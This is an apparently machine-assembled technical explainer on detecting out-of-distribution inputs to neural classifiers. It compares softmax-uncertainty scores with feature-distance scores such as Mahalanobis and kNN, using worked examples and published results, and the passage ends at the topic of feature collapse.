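# Predictive uncertainty and feature distance as signals for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and where each fails

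## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what should a detector find?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labelling an X-ray healthy or diseased. Most modern image and text classifiers are neural networks, which developers fit to a large set of labelled examples. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples held back from the same collection, so the reported figure applies only to inputs of that kind. If a hospital buys a different scanner, or a patient has a disease that was not in the training set, the network still returns one of its classes, often with a high probability.

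Statisticians treat training data as drawn from a probability distribution over pairs of input and label. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). In practice, nobody can say where the training distribution stops. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Their network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased in three steps. The definition doesn't tell us at which step the images became OOD. Strictly speaking, only the training images are ID beyond dispute. By convention, researchers count held-back test images as ID, and altered images or images from another collection as OOD. A good deal of the disagreement in this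 field comes from differences in what people count as OOD.

### From a photograph to two kinds of score

A classifier with three classes (dog, cat and horse) receives a photograph of a dog as a grid of pixel values. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list in the last hidden layer, which typically has several hundred or a few thousand entries, is called the features, or the embedding. Training pushes photographs of the same class towards similar features. A final layer computes one weighted sum of the features per class, and these raw class scores are called logits.

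Suppose the logits are 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each logit (giving about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7) and divides each result by the total, 158.5. The resulting probabilities are 93.6% for dog, 4.7% for cat and 1.7% for horse. These probabilities add up to 100% for any input, even a photograph of an airplane, because the classifier has no classes other than dog, cat and horse.

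The two families of detectors use different points on this path. A feature-distance score measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training images. An uncertainty score is computed from the logits or the probabilities. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 0.936 here; a low value suggests that the input is OOD. Another is predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are; a high value suggests OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither kind of score measures what the user wants to know, which is whether the input came from a different distribution. Feature distance shows whether the features are unusual, and uncertainty shows whether the choice among the known classes is close. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may give an airplane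 features similar to a dog's and confidently label it a dog.

The predictive-uncertainty family starts with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a score and tested it on images, text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average probability of 91%, so they relied only on the tendency of familiar, correctly classified inputs to score even higher, not on the probability itself. The feature-distance family starts with *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which measured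 the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class average. This distance scales each direction by how much the training features vary along it.

### How the data can change

In a covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance, source or style, but the rule that links an input to its correct label stays the same. A common example is a new hospital scanner, which changes how a cancer looks but not whether it is a cancer. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer detector on images from one make of scanner. They set its decision threshold so that sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images cleared). On three other makes, the network still ranked cancers above healthy images well, but its scores had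 shifted, so the old threshold no longer balanced the two shares. The worst result was on a scanner whose images came from Hungary, where sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.295. The reference images were British, so the patients had changed as well as the machine. Realigning the scores, which required no new diagnoses, raised the figure to 0.651.

A semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes absent from training. For example, a network trained before 2020 to recognise bacterial pneumonia had no class for COVID-19 pneumonia, so it could not label those cases correctly. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-image competition fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from training were especially hard, though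 other differences between the two datasets also contributed to the drop.

Concept shift changes the correct label for an input without changing the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a revision of what a label means when new knowledge arrives. For example, if a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130, a patient with a reading of 135 now has hypertension, even though their record is the same. A fixed network computes the same score from that record before and after the change.

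A label-altering change is an edit to an input that changes its correct label, either to an unseen class or to another of the model's known classes. For example, retouching an X-ray to remove a fracture changes the correct label from "fracture" to "normal", both of which are known classes.

The literature uses these names loosely. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses two categories, covariate shift and semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues count both revised labels and new classes as "semantic shift", while *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* classifies COVID-19 pneumonia as "concept shift". Papers on text often use "background shift" for something close to covariate shift.

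The border between covariate and semantic shift also depends on how the classes are worded. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed that was not in the training data is still an ape, so this is covariate shift. A meerkat is a new class in a similar setting ("near OOD"), and a photograph of a house number is a new class in an unrelated setting ("far OOD"). Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give a harder example, a network trained on dogs and vehicles that has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat could count as a new class for this network or as an unusual-looking animal. The answer depends on the list of labels and what the network's owner meant by them, and can't be determined from the network alone.

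### What counts as a correct alarm

People build OOD detectors for at least three purposes. New-class detection means flagging inputs from classes absent from training, for instance to collect examples of the new class and retrain. Failure detection means flagging inputs that the model gets wrong, whatever the cause. The third purpose is noticing that accuracy has dropped over a whole batch of inputs, such as last week's scans, so that someone can investigate. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two problems, but later papers often cited error prediction as their motivation and then measured OOD detection.

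Now give the three-class network a pencil sketch of a dog, when it has trained only on photographs. It answers "dog", and the detector raises an alarm. For new-class detection this is a false alarm, because dog is on the list. For failure detection it is a false alarm as well, because the answer is right. Taken at its word, however, "out-of-distribution" covers the sketch perfectly, and a benchmark that treats covariate shift as OOD will record a success. And if the sketch is one of a thousand that arrived this morning, and the network gets half of them wrong, the person watching over accuracy will be glad of the alarm too. Small changes to the example shift the verdict again:

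| Input | Model's answer | Alarm, judged as new-class detection | Alarm, judged as failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog | dog | false | false |
| Sketch of a dog | cat | false | correct |
| Photograph of a dog | cat | false | correct |
| Photograph of a zebra | horse | correct | correct |

Yang and colleagues found a real example of the case in the first row. They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still named the bird correctly with 98% confidence. Under MSP, the zoomed picture still scored as more familiar than 95.3% of a set of new-class images. Under ViM, a newer score that combines features and logits, the picture scored as more familiar than 99% of those images before the zoom but only 61.6% after it. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a detector can respond strongly to a change that affects neither the label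 nor the classifier's answer.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should detect the model's failures rather than OOD inputs. They call the set of inputs that a model classifies correctly its scope, which differs from the training distribution in two ways. A model can be right on OOD inputs, and rejecting those makes it less available without preventing any errors. It can also be wrong on ID inputs, all of which a perfect OOD detector would accept. Jaeger and colleagues add that the usual test protocol counts accepting an ID image as a success even when the classifier got it wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues work on software that finds the runway during landing. They keep both kinds of monitor but give them separate names and tasks.

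There is also a reasonable case for flagging some inputs that the network classifies correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some covariate shifts hide or remove the evidence a diagnosis needs, as ink on the skin might cover part of a mole. If the network then correctly classifies the mole as benign, it was right by luck, and a monitor should still flag the image. This seems correct for medical images, but it is less convincing for the sketch of the dog, where the ears and muzzle are visible. Some users also need to detect new classes, which calls for a different warning and response than detecting a drop in performance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters its first bicycle and needs to register an unknown category, whereas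 the same system at night may encounter only familiar categories and still perform worse.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold. With a score like MSP, where a high value indicates a familiar input, the detector accepts inputs at or above the threshold as ID and flags the rest as OOD. Raising the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID inputs.

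An invented test has 20 ID photographs and 5 OOD images. Fifteen of the ID photographs have an MSP between 0.90 and 0.99, four between 0.70 and 0.79, and one has an MSP of 0.40. The OOD images have MSPs of 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID inputs. In this example, a threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 ID photographs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five OOD images, which score 0.85 and 0.80, so FPR95 is 40%.

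AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ID input, and random guessing gives 0.5. Pairing each of the 20 photographs with each of the 5 OOD images gives 100 pairs. The OOD images at 0.85 and 0.80 each score below 15 of the photographs, those at 0.60 and 0.50 each score below 19, and the one at 0.30 scores below all 20. So 88 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.88.

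A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still miss two OOD images in five, and published results show the same gap. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers. They report the share of OOD images caught when 95% of ID images are accepted, which is 100% minus FPR95. Plain MSP had an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR95 of 68%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score. In the same test, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR95 of 13%, and the full Mahalanobis method had 0.99 and 4%.

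Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If the invented detector processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD, it catches 60 of those but also flags 5% of the 9,900 ordinary images, which is 495. Only about one in nine flagged images is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and also reported a second measure that depends on the proportions.

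### Scoring one input and testing a batch

Everything so far concerns judging one input at a time, which is what a doctor needs when reading a single scan. Accuracy, however, describes a set of predictions, since a single prediction is just right or wrong. Guérin and colleagues note that one could define OOD unambiguously as a set of inputs on which the model's accuracy falls below a chosen limit, but the term would then no longer apply to a single image.

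Testing inputs in batches also makes small changes detectable. Suppose MSP averages 0.90 on ordinary scans, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.88 after a software update. A drop of 0.02 is too small to detect from one scan, but the average of 1,000 scans has a standard error of only about 0.003, so the drop is more than six standard errors. However, the batch test doesn't identify which patient's scan to hold back, and it can't be run until the batch is full.

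Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor of this sort for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. It uses a moving 14-day window and a statistical test to check whether the model's output probabilities for recent and earlier patients come from the same distribution. It doesn't need the patients' outcomes, which can take up to two weeks to arrive. The monitor detected no shift when two of the hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. It did detect changes in how many times a third hospital ran two other blood tests.

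A shift is harmful only if it pushes accuracy below a set tolerance, so a statistically clear difference between two batches may still be benign. Whether a shift is detected depends on the choice of batch. The Toronto team found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with the years before it, but with the 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

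## How do uncertainty scores work, and when do they fail?

### Four scores from one set of logits

For a classifier with n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, softmax gives class k the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where exp(z) means e to the power of z. Four scores are in common use:

- MSP: the largest of p₁ to pₙ
- Predictive entropy: −[p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ]
- Maximum logit: the largest of z₁ to zₙ
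- Energy score: log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The logarithms are natural, so entropy is measured in nats. A low MSP, maximum logit or energy score suggests that an input is OOD. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) puts a minus sign in front of the energy score, so familiar inputs have low energy in that paper. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, uses the positive form given here.

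The dog photograph described earlier had logits of 5, 2 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each gives the first row of this table and leaves the probabilities unchanged at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The entropy is 0.062 + 0.143 + 0.070, or about 0.27 nats.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 4 | 4.07 |
| 14, 11, 10 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 14 | 14.07 |
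| 4, 3.9, 0 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 4 | 4.65 |

The second row adds 10 to every logit. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. MSP and entropy therefore depend only on the differences between logits, while the maximum logit and the energy score also depend on their overall level.

In the third row, the second class's logit has risen almost to the level of the first. MSP falls sharply, which makes the input look less familiar, while the energy score rises, which makes it look more familiar. The maximum logit doesn't change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) notes that, in general, the logits of classes other than the top one increase the energy score but reduce MSP. It also compared FPR95 on three image networks and found that a different score did best on each: MSP on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3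 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. In the first row, 4 − 4.07 is −0.07, and e to the power of −0.07 is about 0.94. Liu and colleagues argue that the maximum logit and the energy score both tend to be high on familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other loses useful information. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network has an MSP of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The energy scores, 11.19 and 7.11, are much easier to tell apart. Over six OOD collections, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six collections.

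Liu and colleagues also claim that the energy score tracks how densely the training data cover a region, because training tends to raise the score on training examples. The training loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if the network adds a constant to all of an input's logits. The loss therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits on familiar inputs, and it doesn't constrain the logits on unfamiliar inputs at all. The energy score works to the extent that networks produce larger logits for familiar inputs, which they often do.

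MSP and entropy can also differ in how they score inputs when there are three or more classes. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. In practice the difference is usually small. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score closely related to entropy and found its results highly correlated with MSP's.

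### Why confidence can grow away from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, a classifier's probabilities become more concentrated on one class as inputs move farther from the training data.

A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A network that combines ReLUs with weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input x:

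zₖ = vₖ · x + aₖ

Here vₖ is a list of weights, aₖ is a constant, and both can differ from region to region. The theorem makes the very mild assumption that no two classes have the same weights vₖ within a region. If we multiply all the values of almost any input x by a number α, the MSP of the scaled input approaches 1 as α grows.

The proof has three steps:

1. As α grows, the scaled input moves along a straight line away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line that leaves it can't come back. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there for good.
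2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, so it changes at the constant rate vₖ · x. For almost every x, one class has a strictly higher rate than all the others.
3. The gap between that class's logit and each of the others therefore grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the leading class's probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose the three logits in the last region are 2α, α and 0. MSP is 0.67 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, as ODIN does, slows MSP's approach to 1 but doesn't prevent it. The energy score isn't reliable either, because it rises without limit if the leading logit does, making the input look increasingly familiar.

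This behaviour depends on the architecture as well as softmax. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which build each logit from bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the training examples, the bumps fade to zero, so the logits become equal and each of the n classes gets a probability close to 1/n.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, also takes a network outside the theorem, and most transformers use it. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the data. Without it, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. They saw the same behaviour in small finite networks. However, they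 studied networks that predict a number rather than a class, and a classifier with bounded logits can still be very confident. For example, logits of 10, −10 and −10 give an MSP above 0.99999.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To test how much protection this limit gives, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the maximum, so the researchers moved those values back into the valid range. On each of the four networks they tested, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

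Noise images can also be adjusted to produce high confidence without leaving the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed the pixels slightly to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence. The average MSP reached 1.000, compared with 0.949 on real test images. The AUROC fell to 0.035, which means the noise almost always received a higher MSP than the real photographs.

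### Why softmax confidence still works moderately well

Despite these results, MSP does much better than guessing on standard benchmarks. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that softmax scores typically reach an AUROC between 75% and 99%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only one to five percentage points. They attribute the softmax scores' performance to the geometry of the last layer and to what the earlier layers extract from an image.

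The last layer stores one weight vector per class. A class's logit is the length of its weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant for each class that tends to be small in trained networks. Pearce and colleagues found that in trained networks the weight vectors have similar lengths and point in almost evenly spread directions, about 120 degrees apart when there are three classes. MSP flags an input only when its features lie closer to a boundary between classes than most training features do, and the even spacing makes this low-confidence region larger.

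To check that the spacing matters, they trained small networks on three handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. They fixed the arrows in different arrangements before training the remaining layers. All the networks classified at least 99.2% of the digits correctly. The AUROC was 98.9% with evenly spread arrows and 98.6% when the arrows were learned during training, but only 69.5% to 73.6% with three poor arrangements. So two classifiers can be similarly accurate but differ greatly in how well their confidence detects OOD inputs.

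Even spacing helps only because unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features than familiar ones. Training pushes the layers to respond to patterns that separate the known classes and to discard everything else. An unfamiliar image rarely contains these patterns, or contains them in an unusual combination, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class. Shorter features shrink the logits, which lowers MSP. For example, halving the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0) lowers MSP from 0.94 to 0.74. In one of the digit networks, six example digits had feature lengths between 8.1 and 10.0 and an MSP that rounded to 1.0. Four pictures of clothing had lengths between 1.3 and 3.9, and MSPs of 0.994, 0.681, 0.611 and 0.559.

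Pearce and colleagues condense this account into an approximate formula. If r is the length of the features and c is the cosine of the angle to the nearest class arrow, then for n classes

MSP ≈ 1 / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−r(c + 1/(n − 1)))]

The picture of clothing with an MSP of 0.681 had r = 2.4 and c = 0.27. With three classes, the formula gives 0.76, which is roughly right. The formula assumes perfectly even spacing, so it is better for predicting the direction of the effect than for calculating MSP.

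They also tested this filtering more broadly. They reduced the digits to 9-by-9 grids of black and white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it more than 100 million random grids. The grids it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits.

This account and Hein's theorem are compatible because they concern different inputs. In a two-dimensional diagram, the obvious way to create an outlier is to move a training point further out, which is the magnification in the theorem. Pearce and colleagues point out that brightening a digit is not an obvious way to make it OOD, and that most benchmarks use natural images from an unrelated collection. The filtering gives some protection against those images, but Hein's noise experiments show that it gives little against images constructed to defeat it.

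Pearce and colleagues then estimated where the remaining errors come from. They trained a standard network, ResNet18, on each of five image collections in turn and used the other four as OOD. Entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on how common an input's features were in the training data had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to two weaknesses of softmax scores: some OOD inputs land in high-confidence regions, and some training inputs are ambiguous and so have low confidence. They attribute the 7.4 points still missing from a perfect score to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features. No score computed from the features or the logits can separate such images.

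The split depends on how well their statistical model described the training features, since any error in that model would count as overlap. Even so, the result goes against the common view that the main problem is confidence that keeps rising far from the training data. In one example of overlap, a network trained on three types of clothing gave a handwritten digit an MSP of 1.0. The digit had a feature length of 5.8 and a cosine of 0.56, almost the same as a garment from the training classes (5.4 and 0.56).

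### Which label, or any label at all?

Even perfect softmax probabilities omit the probability that an input belongs to any of the known classes, which an OOD detector needs. Softmax probabilities sum to 100% across the known classes, so each one is the probability of a class given that one of the known classes is correct. Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and horses receives a photograph of a zebra, and there is only a 1% chance that the photograph shows one of those three animals. If it does, there is a 94% chance that the animal is a horse. The correct softmax output for horse is then 94%, even though the overall probability that the photograph shows a horse is 0.94 × 0.01, or just under 1%.

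Li and colleagues distinguish "label uncertainty", which is doubt about which known label applies, from "OOD uncertainty", which is doubt about whether the input is ID or OOD. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) could come from a photograph of a dog next to a cat, which is familiar but ambiguous, or from a photograph of a fox, which belongs to none of the known classes. MSP and entropy are the same in both cases, so neither score can distinguish them.

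Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from ambiguity in the data, or epistemic, meaning it comes from limited knowledge and shrinks with more data. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* that a single list of class probabilities doesn't capture epistemic uncertainty.

A study of sleep recordings suggests that detecting ambiguity and detecting novelty are separate tasks in practice. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label sleep stages in mice, then tested them on recordings from other laboratories, other genetic strains and rats. Averaging predictions over many plausible settings of the network's weights often improved the detection of OOD recordings and signal faults, but not of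 passages where two human experts disagreed about the sleep stage.

### Familiar inputs that look uncertain

Li and colleagues measured how much ambiguity hurts detection on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph has one official label, but many show objects from several classes. A picture of a desk might also contain a keyboard and a mouse. The researchers used labels from human annotators to identify photographs with more than one correct label, and tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

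As expected, the networks were much less certain about these multi-label photographs than about other ImageNet images. Li and colleagues then compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. The AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6. The multi-label photographs come from the same distribution as the training data, so an OOD detector should accept all of them.

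For new-class detection, these are false alarms. Some of them may still be useful for failure detection, because when a photograph has several correct answers, the network can easily choose a label other than the official one.

In principle, the energy score should handle ambiguity better because a second strong class raises it, as with the logits (4, 3.9, 0). But Li and colleagues found higher uncertainty on multi-label photographs across various logit-based scores. This is likely because objects in a crowded scene are smaller or partly hidden, which would also lower the top logit.

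### Unfamiliar inputs that look certain

The opposite error occurs when an OOD input has the features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes, automobiles and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. The dog photographs were clear, so poor image quality wasn't the cause.

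They found the same problem in large networks. The Describable Textures collection includes a class called "Striped", which is not an ImageNet class. On networks trained on ImageNet-1K, all the logit-based scores they tried did about as well as guessing at separating these images from ordinary ImageNet photographs. They picked this class because it shows the failure clearly, so the result doesn't represent textures in general.

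Their broader test covered 14 networks and three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, the whole textures collection, and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy, so on average these scores accept most of the OOD images. MSP's results ranged from 44.8% at best, for a very large network on iNaturalist, to 83.2% at worst, for a small ResNet on ImageNet-OOD. A score that ranks inputs at random has an FPR95 of 95%, so all of these are better than guessing, but none is good enough to rely on alone.

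Uncertainty scores can fail even more completely on text classifiers. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on the sentence pairs in Multi-NLI to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. They then used two other collections as OOD: SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which is adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. On SNLI, the FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores, which is no better than guessing. On QNLI, the paper reports an FPR95 above 92% in its text but between 82.6% and 88.4% in its results table. Either way, the scores missed more than four in five of the OOD pairs.

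However, SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so it is a covariate shift with no new classes. If BART labels a caption pair correctly and confidently, a failure detector should accept it. The SNLI result shows that uncertainty scores can't be used to determine where a sentence came from, which matters only if the user needs to know.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found a milder version of this in 2016. They trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, and ran it on tweets and blog posts. On tweets, its average top probability was 81%, and MSP separated them from newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%. On blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers, the average top probability was 93% and the AUROC was only 61%.

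## How do feature-distance scores work, and when do they fail?

The main feature-distance scores differ in how they measure distance and in what they assume about the shape of the training features.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the features have only two dimensions, and the training examples within each class vary a lot in the first (variance 9, standard deviation 3) and little in the second (variance 0.25, standard deviation 0.5). Two inputs lie at displacements of (3, 0) and (0, 3) from a class mean. Both are at a Euclidean, or straight-line, distance of 3, but the first is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, and the second is six, which is extremely rare. Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations, so it is 1 for the first input and 6 for the second.

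The score takes four steps:

1. Average the features of the training examples in each class k to get the class mean μₖ.
2. Subtract its class mean from each training example and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the results. This matrix records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. All classes share the same matrix.
3. For an input with features z, compute the squared distance to each class mean: MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).
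4. Use the smallest of these as the OOD score.

The formula becomes a simple sum if we rotate the axes so that the dimensions no longer vary together. If lᵢ is the displacement along the i-th rotated axis and λᵢ is the variance along it, then for D dimensions

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

Most papers use the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself. In the example, the squared distances are 9/9 = 1 and 9/0.25 = 36, so the distances are 1 and 6.

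This distance suits data in which every class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, explain that such clouds produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, which led Lee and colleagues to suppose that a softmax classifier's features might have this shape. But other shapes can produce the same probabilities, so the features need not have it. Lee and colleagues' full method also changes each input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, then combines scores from all the layers. Most later work uses only the last hidden layer.

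### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance from the first. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and call the squared distance to its centre MD₀. The relative distance to class k is

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

and the smallest value over the classes is again the OOD score. It shows how much worse the best class explains the features than the training data as a whole does.

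For example, suppose two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both dimensions. Over both classes together, the variance is still 1 in the second dimension but 10 in the first, because the means are far apart.

| Features | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), at a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
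| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 4), off to one side | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |

The second dimension doesn't distinguish the classes, so it contributes equally to both distances and cancels out. This removes noise if the second dimension is irrelevant. But if OOD inputs stand out only in that dimension, as in the last row, the relative score can't detect them.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

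The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score doesn't assume that the features have any particular shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it as follows:

1. Divide every feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance from the input's features to those of each training example.
3. Sort these distances and use the k-th smallest as the OOD score.

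After the first step, distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. An angle of 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.17, and 60 degrees gives 1. Using the k-th neighbour rather than the first prevents a single stray training example from making an input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD data.

A statistical test showed that the features of each class were not Gaussian, which favours kNN over Mahalanobis distance. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over five OOD collections was 29.2% for kNN, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 57.7% for MSP. However, Mahalanobis distance did better than kNN on three of the five, including house numbers (9% against 28%), and did much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%).

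### How feature length distorts the distance

If a class's feature vectors followed a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length, because the random variations across dimensions would average out. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the lengths vary much more than this in many image networks, both within and between classes. In one such network, SwinV2-B, inputs with longer features got larger Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so OOD images with short features got small distances, as ID images are expected to. Plain black images are an extreme example because they often activate the network only weakly.

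Short features, which help MSP to flag unfamiliar images, can therefore hide the same images from a Mahalanobis detector.

The effect can outweigh differences in classification accuracy. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its Mahalanobis FPR95 was 58.2% on NINCO, a collection of photographs from new classes. A vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%, and its feature lengths varied roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. Müller and Hein recommend scaling all features to length 1 before computing the means and covariance, which consistently improved results across 44 networks.

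Feature distance improves on MSP modestly on average. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared scores on twelve transformers trained on ImageNet, using five OOD collections. The average FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 40.1% for kNN, 37.2% for both the ordinary and the relative Mahalanobis distance, and 36.0% for Mahalanobis distance with features scaled to length 1. Even the best of these scores accepted more than a third of the OOD images. Results also depended heavily on the network, with the FPR95 of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranging from 25.3% to 45.7%.

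### Differences the network never learned

All these scores work only if OOD inputs have different features from ID inputs. Training can discard the differences, so that the network gives both kinds of input the same features, which is called *feature collapse*.

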